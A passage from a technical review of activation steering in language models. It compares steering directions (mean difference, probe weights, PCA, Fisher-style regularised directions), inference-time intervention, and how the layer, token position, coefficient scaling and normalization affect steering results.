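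A two-dimensional example shows how far apart the two goals can be. Suppose that positive examples exceed negative ones by 2 in the first entry and by 1 in the second, on average, so the mean difference Δμ is (2, 1). Within each class, the first entry has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25, and the two vary independently. The Fisher discriminant, a classical formula for separating two classes, divides each difference by the variance:

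w = Σ⁻¹Δμ = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, whose only nonzero entries in this example are the two variances. The result points about 56 degrees away from the mean difference because the second entry is much less noisy, although it differs less between the classes.

The separation that a direction achieves is the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class:

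| Direction | Gap between average scores | Standard deviation within a class | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (2, 1) | 5 | 4.03 | 1.24 |
| Fisher discriminant (0.5, 4) | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

With bell-shaped classes of equal size, the Fisher discriminant would classify 87% of examples correctly and the mean difference 73%.

We can steer with either direction by starting from the average negative activation and moving a distance equal to the length of the mean difference. Moving along the mean difference changes the first entry by 2 and the second by 1, which leads exactly to the positive average. Moving the same distance along the Fisher discriminant changes the first entry by only 0.28 and the second by 2.22. The second entry ends up 2.4 standard deviations beyond the positive average, where few activations of either class lie.

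This doesn't prove that the mean difference steers better. If the later layers used only the second entry, the Fisher discriminant would steer better, since nearly all of its length is in that entry. Still, there is a reason to favor the mean difference. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) use a result from brain imaging that separates a classifier's filter from the pattern it detects. The filter is the list of weights, and an entry's weight may be large simply because that entry varies little or helps cancel noise in other entries. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the activations gives the pattern, which is how the activations change with the concept. For the Fisher discriminant, the pattern is proportional to the mean difference.

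Trained probes have a similar problem. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) consider a model that represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not at right angles. If the true and false examples can be separated perfectly, logistic regression converges on the boundary with the widest margin, which tilts the weights away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature. The mean difference recovers the truth direction as long as the other feature is equally common among true and false statements. On Llama 2 models and simple factual statements, Marks and Tegmark found that mean differences classified about as accurately as logistic regression and had more causal influence on the models' outputs. They used the covariance correction, which turns a mean difference into a Fisher discriminant, only to classify new examples from the same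 dataset.

### Inference-time intervention

Inference-time intervention (ITI) uses probes to determine where to steer. Li, Patel and colleagues developed it in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) to make Meta's first LLaMA models answer more truthfully. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw answers based on common misconceptions, each with true and false reference answers.

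The method works on attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. Each head has its own output, which is much shorter than the residual stream. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on each question followed by one of its reference answers, and record every head's output at the last token.
2. Train one probe per head to tell true answers from false ones, and measure its accuracy on held-out examples.
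3. Keep the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each of these heads, choose a direction θ of length one, and measure the standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along it.
5. While the model generates its answer, add the same shift to the head's output at every new token.

For a head with output x, the shift is

x′ = x + ασθ

so α counts standard deviations, whereas the coefficient in CAA multiplies the vector directly.

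In LLaMA-7B, many probes did no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3% accuracy. Steering every head scored 35.4% on the main test, while steering only the 48 selected heads scored 42.3%, so the probes were useful for choosing which heads to steer.

ITI still fits the basic formula h′ = h + αv. A fixed matrix maps each head's output into the residual stream, so the shifts within a layer add up to one constant vector. Li and colleagues point out that a developer could store these vectors in the model's bias terms.

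Step 4 leaves the choice of θ open. The obvious candidate is the probe's weight vector, which is already available. Li and colleagues compared it with the mean difference, a random direction, and a direction from contrast-consistent search (CCS), which finds a truth direction without labels. They searched for the best α for each one:

| Direction | α | True and informative | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
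| No steering | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The main score is a truthfulness score multiplied by an informativeness score, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". KL divergence, measured here on ordinary web text, is how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

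The probe weights beat a random direction by only 3.6 points. Li and colleagues concluded that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful answers, and they used the mean difference by default in their other experiments. A paper that describes ITI as adding probe weights is therefore not describing the default version.

The winning direction also disturbed the model more than four times as much as the probe weights did. The stronger push alone probably doesn't explain its lead, because the search over α would have selected a stronger push along the probe weights if that had scored better. But the table doesn't show how the directions would rank if they disturbed the model equally.

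The lead may also be less reliable than it looks. Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.0495 for the winning score over five runs, in a column labeled as percentages. One question out of 817 is worth about 0.12 percentage points, so the figure is probably a fraction. The standard deviation would then be about five percentage points, compared with a lead of 7.5.

Prompting was already a strong alternative to steering in 2023. In a separate test that used 5% of the questions, LLaMA-7B scored 49.5% with worked examples in its prompt, 43.5% with ITI, and 51.4% with both.

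### The first principal component

The best-known direction from representation engineering (RepE) can be found with almost no labels. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) call it the reading vector and find it with a procedure called linear artificial tomography (LAT).

For a concept such as happiness, Zou and colleagues insert each example text into a template that asks how much happiness it contains. They record the activation at the last token and group the recordings into pairs, which can be random. Within each pair, they subtract one activation from the other and rescale the difference to length one. The reading vector is the first principal component of these differences. PCA leaves the sign of this vector arbitrary, so they use labelled examples to decide which sign means more of the concept.

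The order of subtraction matters more than it seems to. As before, write each difference as d = s + e, the concept plus everything else, and suppose that e averages zero over the pairs. Standard PCA begins by subtracting the average of its inputs. If every pair ran from positive to negative, this would remove s, the part that the researcher wants. For behaviours such as honesty, where they know which prompt is which, Zou and colleagues reverse every other difference. Random pairing has a similar effect. The average is then close to zero, and PCA picks the direction u, of length one, that maximises

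(s·u)² + variance of e along u

The first principal component therefore depends on everything that varies between the texts, including the concept. In the two-dimensional example, if every pair has one positive and one negative text that are otherwise unrelated, the first principal component without the rescaling is about (0.98, 0.18). This is tilted 16 degrees from the mean difference towards the noisy entry, whereas the Fisher discriminant is tilted away from that entry.

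Closely matched pairs reduce this problem because they shrink e. Random, unlabelled pairs make it worse, since about half of them contain two texts from the same class and contribute only noise. Zou and colleagues found that, with few examples, a small fraction of their runs did much worse than average, when the sample happened to contain superficial features that the first component captured.

"PCA" in a list of steering methods can mean several other calculations. EasySteer, a software library by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), has two versions. Center PCA takes each pair of positive and negative activations, subtracts their midpoint from both, and applies PCA to all the resulting points. Diff PCA subtracts the negative activation from the positive one in each pair and applies PCA to the differences. Both then flip the vector if the negative examples project further along it than the positive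 ones.

Center PCA and Diff PCA can give different directions, even with only two pairs. Suppose the differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), so the mean difference is (3, 0). Center PCA subtracts each pair's mean, which leaves points at plus and minus half of each difference. These points vary most along (1, 0), the direction of the mean difference. If Diff PCA uses standard PCA, it first subtracts the average difference, (3, 0), which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its first component is then (0, 1), which captures how the differences vary between pairs and is at right angles to the mean difference. Without that subtraction, both methods would give the same direction, but the published formula doesn't specify whether to subtract the average.

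*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores detection and steering separately, uses a third version, which applies PCA to the positive examples alone. This gives the direction along which texts containing the concept differ most from each other, which could easily be their length or format.

Xu and colleagues compared the three kinds of direction on TruthfulQA. The table gives accuracy in per cent, for multiple-choice questions and for open-ended answers:

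| Direction | Qwen2.5-1.5B, choice | Qwen2.5-1.5B, open | Llama-3.1-8B, choice | Llama-3.1-8B, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.1 | 27.2 | 50.6 | 43.5 |
| Mean difference | 60.1 | 30.1 | 56.8 | 45.9 |
| Principal component | 59.2 | 28.5 | 62.7 | 45.3 |
| Probe weights | 56.1 | 25.3 | 56.7 | 44.3 |

The probe weights performed worst of the three directions in every column, and in one column did worse than no steering. Several of the gaps are small for a test of this size. The principal component was clearly best only on Llama's multiple-choice questions, not on the open-ended ones. The table has one row for PCA, although the library offers two versions.

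Zou and colleagues found a sharper contrast with Llama-2-Chat-13B. They built several directions for utility, roughly how pleasant a situation is, and tested how well each classified scenarios and how much it changed the model's continuations of unfinished ones. Logistic regression classified best but barely changed the continuations. The mean difference did best overall, and PCA also did well. Their measure of success was crude, since it only required a sentiment classifier to rate the positively steered text above the negatively steered text.

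The strongest steering results in *Representation Engineering* come from a "contrast vector", a difference computed anew for every input from a pair of opposing prompts, not a fixed steering vector. The contrast vector raised Llama-2-Chat-13B's multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 35.9% to 54.0%, while the reading vector raised it to 42.4%. However, the contrast vector needs more than three times the computation.

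The mean difference can fail too. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model answer more questions correctly by steering it along directions related to success. The seven candidates included a probe's weights, the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers, and three trained adapters. All seven changed the output, but none consistently improved success on held-out questions. The evaluations were small and could have missed a modest gain, but they suggest that a researcher may be able to predict whether an answer will be right without finding a direction that makes it right.

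### Comparing directions at the same side effect

In the ITI comparison, the best-scoring direction also disturbed the model most. Sadeghi and Becker removed this ambiguity by holding the disturbance fixed. They also replaced the usual contest between a probe and a mean difference with a continuous family of directions between the two:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, rescaled to length one

The identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so adding λI increases every variance by λ. When λ is very large, the original variances no longer matter and the direction becomes the mean difference. As λ shrinks, the direction adjusts more to the noise, as a probe does. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry. In the two-dimensional example, τ is 2.125, and the angle to the mean difference is 56 degrees at λ = 0, 26 degrees at λ = τ and 4 degrees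 at λ = 10τ.

They tested 13 values of λ, plus the mean difference itself, on three instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The main experiments used one layer a little before the middle of each model and two concepts, truthfulness (from TruthfulQA) and sentiment (from Yelp reviews).

The probing score was the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

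Sadeghi and Becker measured the side effect as the average KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. For each model and concept, they took the side effect that the mean difference produced at one modest strength, and read off every direction's steering effect at that same level of side effect.

Probing worked best near λ = τ, with scores of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, which is the standard steering vector, scores fell to between 0.60 and 0.89, so in the worst case it barely worked as a detector. Steering was strongest for λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference.

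Sadeghi and Becker also ran a wider test, covering both concepts at ten depths in each of the three models. For each of the 60 combinations, they compared the range of λ that gave probing scores within one standard error of the best with the corresponding range for steering. As before, the steering range lay further towards the mean difference in 59 combinations, although the two ranges overlapped in four of those. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference had a slightly negative effect. The combinations share models and datasets, so they are far from independent, but the consistency across depths makes it unlikely that the result was due to a lucky choice of layer.

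Much of the pattern can be explained by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the behaviour. Directions at the probe end have a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so between a quarter and a half of a push along them has an effect. The budget allows these pushes to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which isn't enough to make up the loss. A calculation based on this assumption correctly predicted where steering would peak in all six main cases. It underestimated some of the effects on sentiment, where other parts of the push evidently helped too.

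#### The best direction is less stable

The family also contains directions that might steer better than the mean difference, though none clearly did for truthfulness in the main experiments. The largest gain was 9.6%, just under the 10% that Sadeghi and Becker had required in advance. The direction at τ had 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect.

Sentiment looked different at first. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction, chosen on one set of reviews and tested on another, steered better. But the experimenters had computed the directions from long review excerpts and steered on shorter ones with an added closing phrase. When they used the same short texts for both, most of the gain went away:

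| Effect of the chosen direction relative to the mean difference (sentiment) | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different texts for building and steering | 1.31 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| Same texts | 1.03 | 1.31 | 0.99 |

The results also depended on the layer. For truthfulness in Qwen, an intermediate direction had a 10% stronger effect than the mean difference at the main layer and 2.4 times its effect six layers later. The mean difference had lost most of its effect by that later layer, so the larger ratio doesn't mean that the intermediate direction steered more strongly there.

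Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating the activation towards the chosen direction instead of adding a vector. In the four cases where rotation could reach the side-effect budget, the best directions for steering were again closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing. Intermediate directions now beat the mean difference for truthfulness, by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen. That result is hard to interpret because the rotation switched on or off depending on the activation, which let intermediate directions push activations further on the test questions than measurements on neutral sentences showed.

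A researcher who wants a single default should probably start with the mean difference. Tuning λ may be worth the effort for a particular task, but a value that worked at one layer or on one kind of text may not work elsewhere.

#### A third concept and transfer between models

The gap between probing and steering was smaller for a third concept, "unknown", which separates questions that a model can answer from those it can't. Steering towards "unknown" should make the model say "I don't know" more often. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on wrong answers that the model did not repeat consistently when asked again. In Llama, steering with the mean difference turned 44% of these into abstentions, and steering with the probe direction turned 32%. In Qwen and Gemma, the two rates were almost equal. So a probe direction can steer well, but its accuracy as a detector doesn't guarantee this.

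Both directions were much worse at correcting answers than at suppressing them. Even when the model could produce the right answer in another attempt, steering along the mean difference corrected only 3 to 11% of errors, about as many as a random direction did.

Probes also transferred between models better than steering vectors did. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text and used them to transfer both. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target model's above-chance probing score, while transferred steering vectors, which were mean differences, kept 44 to 93% of its steering effect. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria they had set beforehand. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may account for part of the loss.

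#### What the closed-form probes leave out

Sadeghi and Becker calculated their probe directions from a formula instead of training classifiers. In theory, logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant give the same direction when the classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, given enough data. Here each activation had several thousand entries, more than the number of examples, so the estimated covariance matrix had no inverse. As λ approaches zero, the family therefore tends to the part of the mean difference that lies outside all the variation observed within the classes, rather than to the Fisher discriminant. A trained logistic probe with little regularisation would instead approach the widest-margin boundary that Marks and Tegmark describe. The best probes in the family, near τ, were accurate detectors, but standard probe software might not produce the same vectors.

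The margin for the true answer can grow without changing which answer the model gives, and a method with a small side effect on Wikipedia sentences may still have a larger one on the task. The experiments therefore don't show how well trained probes steer open-ended text. Li and colleagues tested trained probes on generated answers, and the mean difference again did better, but they did not hold the side effect fixed.

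## Layer, token position, coefficient and normalization

The same steering direction and coefficient can affect a model to very different degrees, because a coefficient of 1 moves an activation further when the vector has been scaled to a larger norm. The effect of a movement of a given size also depends on the layer, the token position and the model.

### Five meanings of a coefficient of 1

The norm of a vector v, written ‖v‖, is its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing v by its norm gives a unit vector, which has the same direction and a length of one. We can compare the common scaling rules using a made-up example in which the activation has norm 100 and the raw steering vector has norm 8. The researcher has rescaled the vectors for all behaviours to a common norm c of 10, and activations have a standard deviation σ of 2 along the steering direction.

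| Scaling rule | Formula | Shift at α = 1 | α needed for a shift of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vector | h′ = h + αv | 8 | 1 |
| Unit vector | h′ = h + αv/‖v‖ | 1 | 8 |
| Common norm across behaviours | h′ = h + αcv/‖v‖ | 10 | 0.8 |
| Fraction of the activation's norm | h′ = h + α‖h‖v/‖v‖ | 100 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviations | h′ = h + ασv/‖v‖ | 2 | 4 |

The largest shift is a hundred times the smallest. Each of the five rules appears in well-known work. Turner and colleagues left their vectors raw, CAA uses a common norm, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses a fraction of the activation's norm. ITI measures the shift in standard deviations of attention-head outputs, not of the residual stream. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) uses the unit vector.

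With a raw mean difference, a coefficient of 1 moves an activation by the average gap between the negative and positive examples, which is a natural unit. Rescaling the vectors to a common norm loses this unit, but makes the same coefficient move activations equally far for every behaviour. For example, if the raw vectors for two behaviours have norms of 2 and 20 and both are rescaled to 10, a coefficient of 1 moves activations by 10 for either behaviour.

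The fraction rule looks extreme in the table because a coefficient of 1 is the top of its range. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* tries values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At a coefficient of 1, an activation of norm 100 is shifted by 100, which turns it by 45 degrees if the shift is at right angles to it. Under this rule the added vector has a fixed direction, but its length is scaled to each token's activation, so it is no longer constant.

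The coefficients used can depend on how the vectors are scaled, even within one paper. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) lists the tokens that a heavily steered model favours at a coefficient of 200, but uses coefficients up to 2,000 for the same kind of plot with normalized vectors.

### Why activations differ in length

A steering vector's size relative to the activation matters because of layer normalization. In most current models, each attention and feed-forward block first rescales its input to a standard length, so its output depends mainly on the activation's direction. Adding a vector of norm 8 at right angles to an activation of norm 20 turns the activation by 22 degrees. The same vector turns an activation of norm 100 by 5 degrees, and one of norm 1,000 by less than half a degree.

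Activation norms generally grow with depth because every layer adds its output to the running total. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* describes this growth as roughly exponential.

Norms also differ between tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva measured this in seven models, three-quarters of the way through the layers, on ten collections of text that included news, code and scientific papers. They report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean. Five of the models show the pattern:

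| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 9% | 150% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before instruction tuning | 9% | 126% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |

In the Llama and Qwen models, last-token activations have similar norms across prompts. Norms vary far more across all prompt tokens, mostly because of the first few. The first token acts as an attention sink, meaning that many attention heads attend to it regardless of its content, and its norm can be disproportionately large. A steering vector of fixed size that has a strong effect at an ordinary token may therefore have almost none at the first.

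Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the wide spread in Gemma's norms to its architecture, which also normalizes the output of each part. But *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured last-token norms in eight models on TruthfulQA questions and answers, and found no such spread in Gemma-2-2B, a model from the same family. Beyond the first three layers, its coefficient of variation was between 5% and 13%. Aparin and Gaintseva found 51% for Gemma-2-9B-it on questions from the same dataset. The two models differ in size and instruction tuning, and one team read the end of the prompt while the other read the end of the answer, so any of these differences could be responsible.

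Dalili and colleagues found coefficients of variation of at most 15% beyond the third layer in all eight models. So for most models, an absolute coefficient means about the same thing at the last token of different prompts within a given layer.

A steering coefficient doesn't carry over from one model to another. For baselines such as CAA and ITI, Dalili and colleagues searched strength ranges taken from earlier work, which were 3 to 4 for Mistral-7B, 4 to 6 for Llama-3.1-8B, 13 to 16 for Qwen2.5-7B and 20 to 23 for Falcon-7B. These models have almost the same number of parameters. Differences in activation norm probably account for part of the gap, although models may also differ in how sensitive they are to a steering vector of a given size relative to that norm.

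### Comparing layers at a constant coefficient

A search for the best layer can go wrong if the same coefficient has a different effect at each layer. CAA gives the vectors for different behaviours the same norm, but that norm may vary from layer to layer. Panickssery and colleagues wanted to preserve the "natural norm" of the activations, which grows with depth. They tried every layer with the same multiplier, picked the best layer, and then tried other multipliers there. They acknowledge that this could have skewed their choice, because different layers may need pushes of different sizes.

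Suppose activations have norm 40 at an early layer and 120 at a later one, and the steering vectors there have norms 8 and 12. At a coefficient of 1, the added vector has 20% of the activation's norm at the early layer and 10% at the later one. The early layer could score higher for that reason alone, and the later one could score higher at a coefficient of 2. The comparison would be fair if the vectors' norms grew in proportion to the activations' norms, but we can't determine whether they did from the layer search alone.

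Another CAA experiment has a similar problem. Panickssery and colleagues took the vectors from layer 13 of Llama 2 and added them at other layers. The effect was even larger at some earlier layers, but activations are shorter there, so a vector of fixed length is also a relatively larger push. The steep drop around layer 17 is harder to explain by norms, which grow gradually. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the model has already used the information by then, so the vector is added too late to have much effect.

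Taimeskhanov and colleagues provide better evidence against very early layers. They tried a wide range of strengths at each layer, so a constant coefficient can't explain their results. When they steered early layers, the tokens that came to dominate at high strengths were less often related to the target concept. The safest approach is to search layers and coefficients together, as Ye and colleagues did, but with 32 layers and ten candidate coefficients, that means testing 320 settings for each concept.

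### Where to write the vector

The choice of token positions determines how many times the steering vector is added. For a 100-token answer, steering only at the last prompt token adds the vector once, while steering at every generated token adds it about 100 times. Steering at every token also adds it once for each prompt token. The same coefficient therefore gives very different total amounts of steering depending on the positions chosen.

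Adding the vector at the last prompt token directly affects the first word of the answer, but it reaches later words only through attention to that one altered position. Its influence probably fades as the answer grows. Adding the vector at every generated token affects each word directly, and each word can also draw on earlier words that the vector has already altered. Adding it across the prompt tokens changes how the model represents the question. A researcher who does this with a relative coefficient may want to skip the first token, because its activation norm is huge in Llama and Qwen models and would make the added vector huge too.

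Taimeskhanov and colleagues normally applied the vector at every position of the prompt. When they applied it only at the last token, the next-token probabilities rose and fell with the coefficient in the same pattern. They measured only the next token in these runs, so the results don't show how long the effect of steering at a single position lasts.

CAA adds the steering vector at every token position after the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues note that this limits how large the coefficient can be before the text degrades, and they suggest that steering at fewer positions might produce a stronger effect for the same loss of text quality.

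The damage can also build up over a conversation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* steered Qwen3-8B through conversations of 20 turns, with five concepts and 30 conversations per method. The model kept its stored activations from earlier turns, so later replies could attend to steered text. The table compares the first three turns with the last three:

| Share of replies | CAA, start | CAA, end | System prompt, start | System prompt, end |
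|---|---|---|---|---|
| On concept | 51% | 50% | 91% | 71% |
| Fluent | 65% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 36% | 10% | 91% | 71% |

CAA kept expressing the concept but got stuck in repetitive loops. The paper's proposed vector, which removes variation shared with other concepts, did much better on the same schedule, with 93% of replies meeting both criteria at the start and 80% at the end. Adding a vector at every generated token therefore doesn't always make the output break down. The researchers chose each method's settings on the first turn, and a strength that works for one reply may be too high over twenty.

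### What happens as the coefficient rises

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out the effect of the coefficient in a simplified language model. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, the model reproduces the probabilities in its training data exactly, and the steering vector is a mean difference. The model gives every token a score by multiplying the activation by that token's weights, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding αv raises each score by an amount proportional to α, which works out as

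p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(αM(z))

Here p(z) is the unsteered probability of token z, and M(z) is the token's average log-probability in the positive examples minus its average in the negative ones. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose we steer towards joy and the model has only three tokens to choose from:

| α | "the" (M = 0) | "happy" (M = 2) | "ecstatic" (M = 3) |
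|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.9% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 27.0% | 61.6% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 64.0% | 32.2% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 21.2% | 78.8% |

"Happy" becomes more likely at first and then less likely, even though it is a joyful word. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises with the coefficient and eventually passes 2. Only the token with the highest M keeps gaining. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general, and that tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. The peaks also shift with the context, so even in this simple model no single coefficient is best for every prompt.

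The two joy words together rise from 4% to 73%, then 96%, then almost 100%, which is the S-shaped curve the theory predicts for the target concept as a whole.

The theory also covers the side effect, measured as the rise in cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Near zero, it is

rise in cross-entropy ≈ ½ α² × (average variance of M)

where the variance is taken over the model's own next-token probabilities in each context. There is no term in α alone because the unsteered model already fits its training text perfectly, so a small step in either direction can only make it worse. Doubling a small coefficient therefore quadruples the damage, while the probability of the target concept rises roughly in proportion to the coefficient. This is a good reason to expect mild steering to be cheap.

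In a real transformer, a very large coefficient α makes the added vector αv much larger than the original activation. Later layers rescale their inputs, so what they add stays bounded. The final normalization then removes the length of the sum and leaves only the direction of v, so the model gives the same next-token probabilities for every prompt. Cross-entropy then stops rising because the output no longer depends on the prompt.

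#### How well the predictions held up

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil, lying and medicine. The probabilities of most of the leading tokens rose and then fell, as predicted. At a coefficient of 200, the leading tokens for joy included "happiness" and "laughter", and those for medicine included "cardiovascular". On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was U-shaped around a coefficient of zero and flattened out at large positive and negative coefficients.

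The S-curve prediction was less reliable. The researchers generated 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength, and a second language model judged whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as "more often true than false" across their additional tests. The curves for lying were messier than those for joy. At some layers and strengths, a hyphen or a full stop became the most likely next token, and the output degenerated before the concept could become dominant.

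Even a clean S-curve may well include gibberish at the top, because the judge was told to accept any word linked to the concept, even if the sentence made no sense. Scores could also be too high at low strengths. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, an early spike in the score came largely from words such as "cold" and "sad", and mostly disappeared once the instructions excluded them.

### The same push whatever is already there

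The basic formula adds αv regardless of how much of the behaviour the activation already contains. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that the coefficient therefore can't determine how strongly the steered model shows the behaviour.

In the earlier example, the raw vector had norm 8. Suppose that negative examples average 10 along its direction and positive examples average 18. Adding the vector moves a prompt that starts at 11 to 19, close to the positive average. It moves a prompt that starts at 18, already at that average, to 26, which is four standard deviations above it.

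Subtracting everything along the direction, a common way to remove a behaviour, has a related flaw. It sets the value to zero, as if zero meant that the behaviour was absent. Here, the negative examples average 10, so zero is further from them than the positive examples are. A function with a non-zero starting point like this is called affine rather than linear, hence the paper's title.

Marshall and colleagues first remove whatever the activation has along v, then put back the average of the negative examples, and only then add the vector:

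h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(μ⁻) + αv

Here proj(x) is the part of x along v, and μ⁻ is the average activation on the negative texts. In the example, the result is 10 + 8α for every prompt. A coefficient of 0 gives the level of a typical negative example and 1 that of a typical positive one, whereas in the basic formula 0 leaves the model unchanged. In the original tests, which were on refusal, the behaviour depended less on the prompt than with plain addition, though coefficients slightly below 0 and above 1 worked best. Marshall and colleagues also point out that plain addition may be better when the aim is only to bias a model towards a behaviour while still letting the prompt affect how strongly it appears.

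In 2026, Dalili and colleagues tested a steering method that weakens the push when an activation already points towards the desired behaviour. Removing this feature raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's TruthfulQA answers that were truthful from 74.8% to 81.5%, but cut the share that were informative from 88.2% to 52.1%. The share that were both fell from 63.6% to 34.3%. Removing the feature also made the average push larger. When they shrank the pushes to compensate, the share that were both recovered only to 50.4%, so adjusting the push to each activation had a sizeable benefit beyond reducing its average size.

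The benefit may not be general. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, the combined score was highest, at 71.2%, when the push did not depend on what was already in the activation, compared with 68.4% at the default setting. That test didn't correct for the average size of the push. The method also computes a new direction for each activation, so neither result applies directly to a fixed steering vector.

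### Three remedies and what they leave open

#### Relative strength

Scaling the steering vector to a fraction of the activation's norm adjusts for differences in norm between layers, tokens and models. With a coefficient of 0.1, the added vector is always 10% as long as the activation. The researcher must still choose the fraction, the layer and the token positions to steer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* tried the whole range of strengths for each method and kept the best score, so relative scaling made the search comparable between models but didn't remove the need for it. Relative scaling also doesn't resolve the affine objection, because two activations of equal norm have the same vector added even if only one already shows the behaviour.

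#### Rotation at constant length

Rotation turns the activation towards the steering direction and keeps its norm. If s is the unit steering vector and u is the unit vector along the rest of the activation, one version is

h′ = ‖h‖(γs + √(1 − γ²) u)

γ is the cosine of the angle between the new activation and s. Every token ends up at the same angle to s, however much of the concept it started with. This partly addresses the affine objection, although a cosine of zero still counts as neutral in the formula.

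The usual argument for rotation is that an activation's direction represents concepts, not its length. Aparin and Gaintseva found good support for this. A probe for truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 81.6% on ordinary activations, 81.1% on activations rescaled to length one, and 53.8% on length alone.

Preserving the activation's norm isn't necessarily best. If an activation of norm 100 starts at right angles to s, rotating it to γ = 0.7 shrinks its component perpendicular to s from 100 to 71. Adding a vector to reach the same angle leaves that component at 100 and increases the norm to 140. Aparin and Gaintseva found that, at high strengths, adding often kept perplexity lower and preserved more general knowledge than rotating did. When they rotated to γ = 0.7 and then increased the norm by 20%, perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8, while the task scores hardly changed.

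One suggestion is that an activation with a larger norm has more room for information other than the concept. Another possibility is that later layers change such an activation less. These layers rescale their inputs, so the norm doesn't affect the input they compute with, but adding their outputs to a larger activation shifts its direction less.

Length did not always matter, though. When Aparin and Gaintseva added a fixed vector and then restored the original norm, the results were close to those of plain addition. Rotating every token by the same angle did much more damage at high strengths than rotating every token to the same target angle, even though it also preserved the norm. Anyone using rotation therefore still has to choose between these two methods and set the angle, the final length, the layer and the tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva tested only one layer per model and offer no rule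 for choosing the length.

#### A fixed side-effect budget

The third remedy is to compare interventions that degrade the model equally, instead of comparing coefficients, as Sadeghi and Becker did for their directions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a version of this for choosing the coefficient. The researcher first finds the largest value the model tolerates before it clearly degenerates, for example by concentrating on a few tokens or ignoring the prompt. Below that limit, they pick the value that expresses the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a chosen threshold. For a constant vector, choosing the coefficient this way makes the scaling rule irrelevant.

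Choosing the threshold still takes judgment, as does choosing the layer, the write position and the text on which to measure the damage. The choice of text can matter a great deal. Dalili and colleagues built their steering method on TruthfulQA and tested Llama-3.1-8B on other tasks. Their full method includes a gate that weakens or switches off steering on prompts unlike the examples. Without the gate, accuracy fell from 61.6% to 44.4% on MMLU and from 48.7% to 0.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Measuring the budget only on MMLU would have shown a serious loss but not the almost complete failure at arithmetic.

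## How the example prompts change the vector

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how much the wording of the contrast pairs matters when the formula and layer stay the same. They used CAA on Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13, with 36 datasets of two-option questions, each about a different behaviour or attitude. For each dataset, they built seven vectors from the same 250 training questions and tested each vector on 500 other questions.

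### Seven versions of the same questions

The seven prompt types combine three ingredients:

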